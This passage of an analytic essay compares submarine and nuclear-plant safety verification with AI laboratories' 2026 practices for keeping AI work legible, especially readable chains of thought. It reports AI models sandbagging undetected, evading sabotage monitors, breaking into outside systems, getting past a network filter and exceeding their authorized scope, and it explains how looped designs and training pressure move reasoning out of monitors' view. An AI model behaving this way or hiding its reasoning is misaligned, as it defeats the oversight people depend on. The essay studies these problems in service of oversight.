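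Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, while Leveson lists 15. Since then the Navy has lost one, USS Scorpion. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because at least six of the earlier submarines sank after collisions, which better pipe joints would not have prevented. Losses had also become rarer before the programme began. Leveson's list includes only two between the end of the Second World War and the Thresher accident, or about one every nine years. At that rate the Navy could have expected to lose four or five in the next 40 years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 6%. Safety probably did improve, but better sonar and training may be part of the reason.

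More direct evidence came in 2005, when USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. The collision killed one sailor and crushed the bow, but the crew surfaced the submarine, one of the two things SUBSAFE is meant to make possible.

Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification, sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. Leveson explains that the Navy, under Cold War pressure to shorten overhauls, had cut back Scorpion's 1967 overhaul and deferred its SUBSAFE inspections. The programme's own demands had also made some parts scarce, including seawater piping. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, but the most likely one is that a torpedo exploded in Scorpion's torpedo room. SUBSAFE would not have prevented that, so it is fair to leave Scorpion out of the programme's record. But the Navy didn't know what would sink Scorpion when it deferred the inspections, less than five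 years after Thresher sank.

### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE has only two aims, to keep seawater out and to make sure a submarine can surface if water gets in. Separate programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy identifies the structures and systems that matter for the two aims and applies the strict rules only to them.

Inside the boundary, every item needs "objective quality evidence", a record based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Examples are a weld record, a pressure-test result or a signed form approving a departure from the design. Sullivan told Congress that without such evidence the Navy has no basis for certifying the work, however well done. The Navy must therefore treat even a perfect weld as uncertified if its record is lost.

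The Navy divides authority over certification among three offices. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and following the rules. A separate technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. The safety office audits the work. Any of the three can stop a certification until the others resolve its objection. Boeing's authorized representatives had no comparable power over the 737 MAX.

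The safety office audits organizations, including Navy headquarters, as well as submarines. At annual training, headquarters staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened.

### From a piece of metal to a certified submarine

A valve in a seawater pipe shows how the parts work together. The steps below are based mainly on overhauls at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine, which NASA (2002) studied in a benchmarking exchange with the Navy.

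1. The purchase contract specifies the material and the tests it must pass. The supplier sends the valve with its test records.
2. The shipyard inspects the valve on arrival and tests the metal without damaging it. For critical parts this can include a full quantitative analysis.
3. The shipyard marks and stores the valve. Before installing it, workers can check the marking against a Navy database to confirm that the material is certified.
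4. Opening the old pipe starts a procedure called re-entry control. The people who authorize, perform and certify the work all sign for their part, and the shipyard's quality office signs at the end.
5. The shipyard audits its own work. In a major overhaul, the Navy's safety office then checks a broad sample of records and traces at least three critical components in depth.
6. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the technical authority and safety office in the room. The official must hear any dissent before approving sea trials.
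7. The crew rehearses at the pier and then takes the submarine to sea. A second review follows before the Navy allows unrestricted operation.

The Navy keeps the records for the submarine's whole life and inspects critical equipment at fixed intervals. If an inspection is overdue, it can forbid the submarine to dive unless the technical authorities grant a waiver. The auditors will probably never trace this valve in depth. If a submarine had 1,000 such components and the auditors picked three at random, each would have a 0.3% chance of being picked. The system depends much more on honest records from everyone who handled the valve than on the final audit.

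### Naval Reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. He wanted authority over both the research, which belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, and the ships, which belonged to the Navy, so he made it a joint organization of the two. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an executive order to preserve this arrangement, and Congress later made it law. The director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years and also holds a senior post in the Energy Department, the commission's successor. With such a long term, the director is more likely than most managers to still be in office when a weakened check causes an accident.

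Naval Reactors controls every stage of a reactor's life, from research and design to operation and disposal. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* describes how Bowman ran it as director in 2003, when it had about 380 people at headquarters and 103 reactors. About 50 people reported directly to him, and he personally interviewed every officer who applied to join. His staff first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then considered cost and schedule. If they needed more time or money, they asked for it. They brought disagreements to him with the facts on both sides.

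Naval Reactors organizes safety in almost the opposite way to SUBSAFE. Bowman made safety part of each engineer's job because he did not want a separate department policing everyone else. He still kept a small group to check independently that the staff were not "normalizing" threats. The programme also teaches its staff about the Challenger accident in a seminar based partly on Diane Vaughan's book. NASA managers attended the 143rd session in May 2003, according to NASA (2003).

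Two other practices address problems that have damaged checks elsewhere. Naval Reactors encourages its engineers to write "Why?" documents that record the reasons for technical decisions, much as Trevor Kletz recommended doing for safety rules. It also pays its main contractors their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument that a flat wage can be best when an employer can't measure everything that matters.

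By 2003 the programme had accumulated more than 5,400 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident. That is strong evidence of safety, but if the true risk were one accident in 1,800 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5% chance of such a clean record. At that rate, the Navy could expect an accident about every 17 years with its 103 reactors. The record is also the programme's own and depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The loss of Thresher does not, although its reactor shut down when the crew needed propulsion, which helped to sink the submarine. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), a federal oversight body, offers some outside support for the programme's claims. It called the programme a model and noted that its workers received significantly less radiation than workers in the Energy Department's programme as a whole.

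### Slips and strains

The Navy had to intervene to keep SUBSAFE strong. In 1984 it ordered a thorough evaluation of the program, and in 1985 it set up an independent safety and quality office. The office's audits found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components failed in ways that raised doubts about the quality of the work. A group of senior reviewers then concluded that people had grown complacent from past success and were beginning to treat standards as goals. The Challenger accident in January 1986 made the review more urgent.

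The same kind of decline preceded the shuttle accidents, but the Navy found this one before it lost a submarine. The Navy had audited shipyards since 1963, but the present organization's independent safety office did not exist for the programme's first 22 years, so it can't explain why no certified submarine sank in that time.

The next strain came after the Cold War, when submarine orders fell from five a year to one every two years. NASA reported that by 1998 the Navy's engineering command was losing about 750 engineers a year. The command had hired 1,000 new engineers by 2002, a net gain of 300, so that older engineers could train them before retiring. In 2003, Sullivan still worried that further cuts would leave too few people to oversee submarine construction and maintenance properly.

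The evidence that verification relies on can be falsified, as happened at Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which cast steel for submarine hulls. Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, admitted in a 2021 guilty plea that she had falsified the results of strength and toughness tests from 1985 to 2017. The false results covered more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. Bradken agreed in 2020 to pay $10.9 million, and a court later sentenced Thomas to two and a half years in prison. Prosecutors did not claim that any hull had failed, but the Navy had to spend more on monitoring and maintaining the affected submarines.

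Thomas thought one of the Navy's requirements, a test at −100°F, was "stupid". She may have been wrong about the steel, but she was not obviously acting for money, and we can explain what she did without bonuses or competition. Nobody was likely to catch her by reading the records, because they looked complete. The shipyard's tests on arrival would not necessarily have helped either, because they left the metal intact, and measuring toughness requires breaking a sample.

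For this steel, SUBSAFE's "objective" evidence therefore depended on the word of one person employed by the maker. The Navy could have tested samples itself from a few castings chosen at random. About half the batches had false results, so a sample of five would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of them, although retesting might not have exposed every falsification. One of Thomas's colleagues noticed the altered results in 2017.

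In September 2024 the Newport News shipyard in Virginia disclosed that some of its welders had knowingly departed from required procedures on submarines and aircraft carriers. The Navy judged that the affected ships already in service were safe to operate. The shipyard reported the problem itself, as it should under the system, but only after the welders had finished the work.

The yards were also behind schedule. In an April 2024 review, the Navy expected the first Columbia-class missile submarine to be 12 to 16 months late and one group of attack submarines to be about three years late. Such delays make it more tempting to shorten required inspections, though they don't show that verification has failed.

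At least once, the Navy followed the rule even though it meant losing the use of a submarine. The attack submarine USS Boise lost its permission to dive in 2017 because its overhaul was overdue and no public shipyard had room for it. The Navy kept it in port for years instead of letting it dive without the required work. The Navy had responded to similar pressure in 1967 by sending the submarine Scorpion back to sea.

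### Why did these programmes last?

The table compares SUBSAFE with the space shuttle programme before it lost Columbia in 2003. The comparison is useful because the Navy and NASA both ran dangerous machines for the government, and both had already lost a crew by then in a widely publicized accident.

| Possible reason | SUBSAFE | Shuttle before Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| One government buyer | Yes | Yes |
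| No rival seller to lose to | Largely | Yes |
| Protected budget | Only in part | No |
| Narrow scope | Yes | No |
| Remembered disaster | Thresher | Challenger |
| Requirements set outside the programme | Yes | Mostly no |

The shuttle also had a single buyer, so having one does not explain the difference. Thresher's buyer was the same Navy, which accepted it with hundreds of suspect joints. A single buyer can insist on a check that no individual passenger could demand, but it can also give up that check to get the ship sooner.

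Having no rival seller probably helps more. Electric Boat and Newport News, the two yards that build American nuclear submarines, agreed to cooperate on the Virginia class instead of competing for the contract, so neither had to undercut the other by skimping on tests. But schedule pressure can arise without commercial competition. The Navy shortened Scorpion's overhaul because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and NASA was under intense schedule pressure even though it had no competitor for the shuttle's work.

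NASA's benchmarking team described SUBSAFE as fairly immune to budget pressure and gave the reason as "no certification, no submarine". The Navy's engineering workforce shrank and its shipyards lost skilled people, but the Navy protected its power to refuse certification, so a programme manager still could not save money by delivering an uncertified submarine.

Narrow scope makes such a power easier to keep. If every cabin fitting needed the same evidence as a hull valve, managers would have a good case for exceptions, and exceptions would become routine. A narrow programme also leaves other dangers to someone else. SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent fires like the one that killed three men on the diesel submarine USS Bonefish in 1988. Narrow scope can't fully explain why SUBSAFE lasted, though, because Naval Reactors covers everything about a reactor and has lasted even longer.

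Remembering a disaster is clearly not enough to sustain verification. The Navy deferred Scorpion's inspections while the loss of Thresher was still recent, and NASA's staff all knew about Challenger when they dismissed the danger from foam. Yearly training may remind people of a disaster they did not experience, but nobody has tested how much it changes their work. The Navy became complacent in the 1980s despite knowing about Thresher, and a new office and a hard review exposed the complacency.

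The last row of the table looks most important. NASA's 2002 report noted that shuttle and other programme managers had full authority over their own technical requirements, subject to higher-level policy. A manager whose programme was behind schedule could therefore also decide that a requirement was too strict. The Navy's submarine programme managers had to ask someone who was not responsible for the schedule before changing a requirement. The director of Naval Reactors is responsible for both the schedule and the technical requirements, but the relevant technical managers must agree to critical decisions, and the director stays long enough to deal with the results.

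Senior people also share some of the danger. Many submarine designers and managers, including contractors, go to sea on the trials of submarines they have worked on, and 17 of the people who died on Thresher were civilians. Under the cost rule, these designers and managers bear part of the damage in a way no fine could match. Few other products can expose their makers to danger in this way. A Boeing manager who took a single flight on the 737 MAX would have faced very little risk, because the fault was rare.

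These comparisons involve only a few organizations, and people study SUBSAFE because it succeeded. The comparisons can rule out some simple explanations, such as having a single buyer, more firmly than they can establish the right explanation.

### Checking among commercial operators

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run American nuclear power plants created their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first president was a retired admiral who had commanded Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine. INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, including experienced staff from other companies. It gives the plant a confidential rating, and the industry's chief executives hear how their plants compare.

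Joseph Rees explained why companies accept this in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). An accident at one plant can turn the public and the regulator against all of them, so every operator has reason to worry about the worst operator. Suppose an accident would cost the plant's owner $2 billion and each of 49 other operators $500 million in shutdowns and new rules. Together, the others would lose $24.5 billion, so they should be willing to pay to inspect a plant whose owner would rather not pay for it.

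Safety can also be good business for competing companies when the public fears the whole industry's product. When Boeing was trying to build a market for air travel after the Second World War, the accident rate left only 20% of the public willing to fly, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. But each company is still tempted to rely on the others to protect the industry's reputation.

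Insurance gives INPO some power over a company that yields to this temptation. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums, so a poor rating costs a company money before anything goes wrong. Shavell pointed out that insurers usually struggle to see how carefully a customer works. INPO's inspectors supply some of that information.

Peer pressure alone was not enough to fix Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticized the plant privately for years, but its owner did not make the necessary changes. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on having the regulator behind it.

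INPO also did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which grew for years at a member's plant. Because its ratings are confidential, outsiders can't easily find out how often it catches or misses such problems. Secrecy may make plant staff more candid with inspectors, but the public then has to trust an organization that the operators fund.

Most operators also faced little competition when they founded INPO. They were local monopolies whose prices state regulators set, so they could often recover the cost of safety work from customers. Many plants later moved into competitive electricity markets, which provided a better test of whether competition erodes safety. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse at these plants and by some measures improved. One likely reason is that a plant in a competitive market earns nothing while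 it is shut down, so its owner gains by preventing the common faults that stop it. That incentive is weaker for a rare fault that lets the plant keep running, as the hole at Davis-Besse did.

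## Legibility constraints at AI laboratories

At AI laboratories, people review the code that AI writes, record why they chose a design, decide which research to do, and keep models' chains of thought readable. These practices keep the work understandable to people, but the laboratories set most of them themselves and can usually relax them without asking anyone. The US Navy, by contrast, can forbid a submarine to dive if its inspections are overdue. Most of the evidence concerns chains of thought, because OpenAI has tested several generations of its models and published the results.

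### Four constraints and what they cost

| Constraint | Main cost | Who could see it lapse |
|---|---|---|
| People review AI-written code | Engineers' time | The company's own engineers |
| People record why they chose a design | Time now, for a benefit later | Whoever has to change the system next |
| People direct the research | Slower work, and sometimes worse choices | The researchers and managers involved |
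| Chains of thought stay readable | Computing power | The developer, and outsiders if it publishes tests or lets them in |

Anthropic's figures suggest how quickly the time needed for code review can grow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who used to spend 10% of her time on review would need 80% to review eight times as much code with the same care. One who used to spend 15% would need more time than she has. Human review has already become the constraint on development at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

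Anthropic now also has Claude review proposed changes before they join its shared code. Looking back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic found that such a review would have caught about a third of them. Those bugs had passed the checks in use at the time, which is a good reason to add an AI reviewer. To justify dropping human reviewers, Anthropic would need to know the share of bugs they catch that Claude would miss.

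AI laboratories can put off writing down their reasons as easily as ordinary software teams can. A written record would help on the days one Anthropic employee described, when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer deploying a model whose reasoning people can't follow might record its reasons for doing so in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release.

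Human direction of research takes little time, but a laboratory gives up more by keeping it as AI judgment improves. Anthropic tested its Claude models' judgment on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models the work up to that point, asked what they would do next, and had another Claude judge whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model's step was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment in general. But a researcher who finds that Claude's suggestions are usually good will probably approve more of them with little thought. The records would still show a human decision each time, so an outsider could hardly tell that anything had changed.

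### How far the laboratories say research is automated

Outsiders' knowledge of this depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The laboratories' figures are all self-reported and measure different things.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Output in lines of code rose eightfold, but Anthropic warns that this measures quantity rather than quality and almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

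Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Work counts as led by Claude even though people supervise it, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi includes the figure in a list of critics' complaints about the company.

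OpenAI describes its research automation as a type of worker rather than a share of the work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it claimed to have built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

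None of these figures measures how well people understand the work. If Claude wrote all of a company's code and engineers carefully read every line, the work would be more legible than if Claude wrote half and nobody read it.

### Why chains of thought can be informative

Korbak and Balesni's paper was an early argument for keeping models' reasoning readable, and its co-authors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal what a model is doing. Models have to write out their reasoning on hard problems, and they tend to do so even when they don't need to.

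Most advanced language models are Transformers, networks in which information passes upward through a fixed number of layers. To bring a result from the top layers back to the bottom, the model has to write it down and read it again. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each performs one step. A problem that takes 1,000 steps in a row needs ten passes, so the model must write something down at least nine times along the way. People can usually understand these notes, because models learn to write from human text.

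After OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators in July 2026 relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*) that reading them was one of the only ways to do so.

A model's written reasoning is never a complete record. A model can take a harmful action that needs little reasoning without writing anything revealing, and Korbak and colleagues warned that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. A plausible explanation can also mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an AI monitor missed more violations when it read the full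 reasoning as well as the record of actions. Other tests have found that reading the reasoning helps.

### How the text stops being informative

Training can make a chain of thought less informative. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. If the reward depends only on the answer, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. But suppose a grader also reads the reasoning and deducts points when the model cheats and writes that it is going to. The model may then learn to stop cheating or to cheat without saying so, and its reasoning will look better in either case.

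The pressure can also be indirect. If the developer rewards answers that look good to people, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good too, because the same network writes both. A reward for brevity may lead the model to leave out important steps. Even without these pressures, long training for correct answers may make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English, since nothing rewards the model for keeping it readable.

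OpenAI's stated practice is to keep chains of thought away from its automated graders, but it disclosed that graders had accidentally seen them during some training of recent models. It also gave evidence that this had done little damage. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. This was erosion in the strict sense, because nobody had decided to accept the risk. Only OpenAI could have noticed the lapse, since nobody else can see how it trains its models.

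A developer can also move reasoning out of the text by changing the network. A looped Transformer sends its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. If 20 of the 100 layers in the example form a block that runs ten times, each pass contains 280 steps. The same 1,000-step problem then needs four passes and as few as three notes, and the rest of the reasoning exists only as numbers inside the network.

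### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict things about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, such as whether the model is deceiving someone. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two parts of monitorability, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that matters). A model that writes clear English can therefore still be hard to monitor if it leaves out important reasoning.

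OpenAI's early results were encouraging. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to harm monitorability much. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In April it released many of its tests and added results for older models to those models' system cards so that outsiders could follow the trend.

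By September the trend had worsened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. The system card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thought the danger might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

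OpenAI also found that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Better behaviour would partly offset the loss of monitorability, but Astra could also have received fewer flags because it is harder to monitor. How much this matters depends on whether the flags came from the model's actions or its written reasoning.

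### Did OpenAI trade readability for lower costs?

A laboratory has at least two commercial reasons to accept less readable reasoning. The first is cost. Part of Astra's network is looped, and Kahn reports that looped Transformers have matched standard ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power. He also reports that many business customers were complaining about the cost of advanced AI. The second reason is that hiding some of the reasoning makes it harder for a rival to train a cheaper model on it.

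Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million running a standard model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, or $20 million if it covers all of this work. If a looped design would do the same work for between $10 million and $50 million, forgoing it would cost the laboratory $50 million to $90 million. Monitoring the model's reasoning may therefore cost much less than keeping that reasoning legible. OpenAI loops only part of Astra, so its saving is presumably smaller.

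A milder way to keep a model's reasoning readable is to use more compute. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor. It called the extra compute a "monitorability tax".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. He expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that did not depend on such designs. A study he co-wrote two months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), partly supports him. He and his colleagues found that models which predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated data can increase models' control over the text. But they also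 found that some architectural changes increased unwritten reasoning. They concluded that models "will become harder to monitor" through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

The study acknowledges that these measures are indirect. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitors.

OpenAI measured the decline before releasing Astra and published the result, so it accepted the loss knowingly. This is the closest a laboratory has come in public to giving up legibility for a commercial advantage. But the evidence doesn't show how much of the decline came from the cheaper design rather than a more capable model, or that a particular rival forced the choice.

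Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, had thought a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning made a model much safer.

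The loss may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its output. This stage improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, without training against a monitor. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a model like Astra, and a laboratory would have to pay for the extra training.

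### The researchers OpenAI fired

By the summer of 2026 the 2025 paper's lead authors, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, were working at OpenAI. Balesni and others there wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. On October 1 OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who also co-wrote the paper, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

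OpenAI had been investigating how details of Astra's design reached the press. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company told reporters that the three researchers had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Balesni believes the company fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

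OpenAI has not said exactly what information it says the fired employees mishandled, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Nothing public shows that the proposal led to the firings. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal, whose report the Hindustan Times carried, that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If he is right, outsiders are now less likely to hear about a lapse, whatever OpenAI's reasons for the firings were.

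### Pledges and pauses

Most of the laboratories' other retreats and restraints in 2026 concerned safety in general. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

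This ties a safety rule directly to what rivals do. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, so the laboratories need a way to pause together and verify that everyone has done so. The teams in the race model described earlier would also gain from an enforceable agreement. Because Anthropic changed the policy openly, the change was a repeal rather than a case of erosion.

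Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered critics by listing decisions that had cost the company money. According to thezvi, the list included delaying the Mythos model, aggressively filtering biological information and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

The laboratories have also stopped work they wanted to continue. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways the company's tests had not anticipated. OpenAI restored limited access after adding monitoring. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped more work in late September after an agent in training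 got past a network filter.

Anthropic described a similar pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after disclosing that its models had broken into real organizations during misconfigured tests.

One of these pauses also strengthened a legibility constraint. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools. It now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It examines the models' available reasoning, actions and internal activity. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

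Most of the pauses followed incidents, which shows that a laboratory will accept a delay of a few weeks after a visible failure. But a chain of thought can become less informative for years without causing such a failure. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence of restraint. According to Reuters (2026), OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but held it back because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The company acted before any customer had used the model, though it had just dealt with the September incident.

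### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at his company too. On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Most of their work concerns safety testing in general. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Two other projects directly concern legibility. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One of the four questions in its *A Pilot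 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its safeguards.

The assessors will have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can ask for others. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

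The rules for publication are better. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may also say publicly when it can't assess something.

The assessors may also have more material than they can read, and AI analysis of it may be hard to follow. Three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

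Governments could require some of this access by law, and laboratories are trying to influence such laws. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would have barred states from requiring independent evaluations. After criticism, the company said it would rewrite that part and let states set standards for evaluators.

Trade secrets are a particular problem for legibility. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" but told its own employees not to share model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. The architecture largely determines how much a model can work out before it writes anything. METR could partly get around this by giving each new model hard problems and forbidding it to write out any reasoning. If successive models solved more of these problems,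 METR would know that the chain of thought was becoming a less complete record of their reasoning, even if Anthropic never explained why.

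## The argument from precedent to AI laboratories, premise by premise

The laboratories' own record is too short to show whether they will keep their legibility constraints. People who expect them to drop these rules can argue from older industries instead:

1. Keeping AI-produced work legible slows AI research.
2. A laboratory that is slow loses out to its rivals.
3. Outsiders can't see whether a laboratory keeps its legibility constraints.
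4. Under such conditions, verification has usually eroded.
5. AI laboratories have nothing comparable to what preserved verification elsewhere.

Therefore, competition will strip the constraints away.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make a similar case about AI safety work in general. They identify four mechanisms behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four are already at work in AI laboratories.

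An argument that needs five premises is weaker than it sounds. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only about a third of the time. The conclusion could still be true if one premise were false, but it would need a different argument.

### What legibility costs a laboratory

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people spend ten of them reviewing AI-produced work. Dropping the review makes the project about 11% faster. Now suppose better AI does the other 90 days' work in nine. Review then takes ten of the project's 19 days, and dropping it makes the project more than twice as fast. The first premise may therefore become truer as AI improves, even if review takes no longer.

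But legible work also helps the laboratory itself. Engineers who can follow a program or a model's reasoning can find out why an experiment failed. If dropping the review brought a 20% chance of a hidden bug that delayed work by 50 days, the expected delay would be ten days, as long as the review takes. Alaska Airlines got no everyday benefit like this from measuring its jackscrews, so in this respect laboratories have a better reason to keep their checks. The benefit comes mainly from finding common bugs, though, so it gives a laboratory less reason to keep work legible in order to catch rare failures that would mostly hurt other people.

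Laboratories clearly believe the second premise. The blog post *Profitable Panic* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, telling MIT Technology Review that the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot and take ourselves far off the frontier". The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), another blog post, describes a clause in OpenAI's safety framework that lets the company lower its requirements if a rival ships first. Anthropic's revised policy on pausing also depends on what its competitors do.

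None of this shows how much a laboratory would lose by being slow. The pauses of 2026 suggest that a laboratory can withstand a delay of a few weeks, but OpenAI kept selling its existing products while it paused training. A legibility constraint slows work all the time, so the total loss could be greater than from a short pause.

The loss also depends on whether rivals accept the same constraint. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that most leading developers seem to consider readable reasoning important, but that each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that the others will too. A rule that bound all of them would slow everyone without changing who leads. The second premise is therefore true only while no such rule exists.

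Readable reasoning also faces threats other than competition. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a training reward that doesn't match what the developer wants can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A laboratory with no rivals could make the same mistake, so less readable chains of thought wouldn't by themselves show that competition was responsible.

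### What outsiders can see

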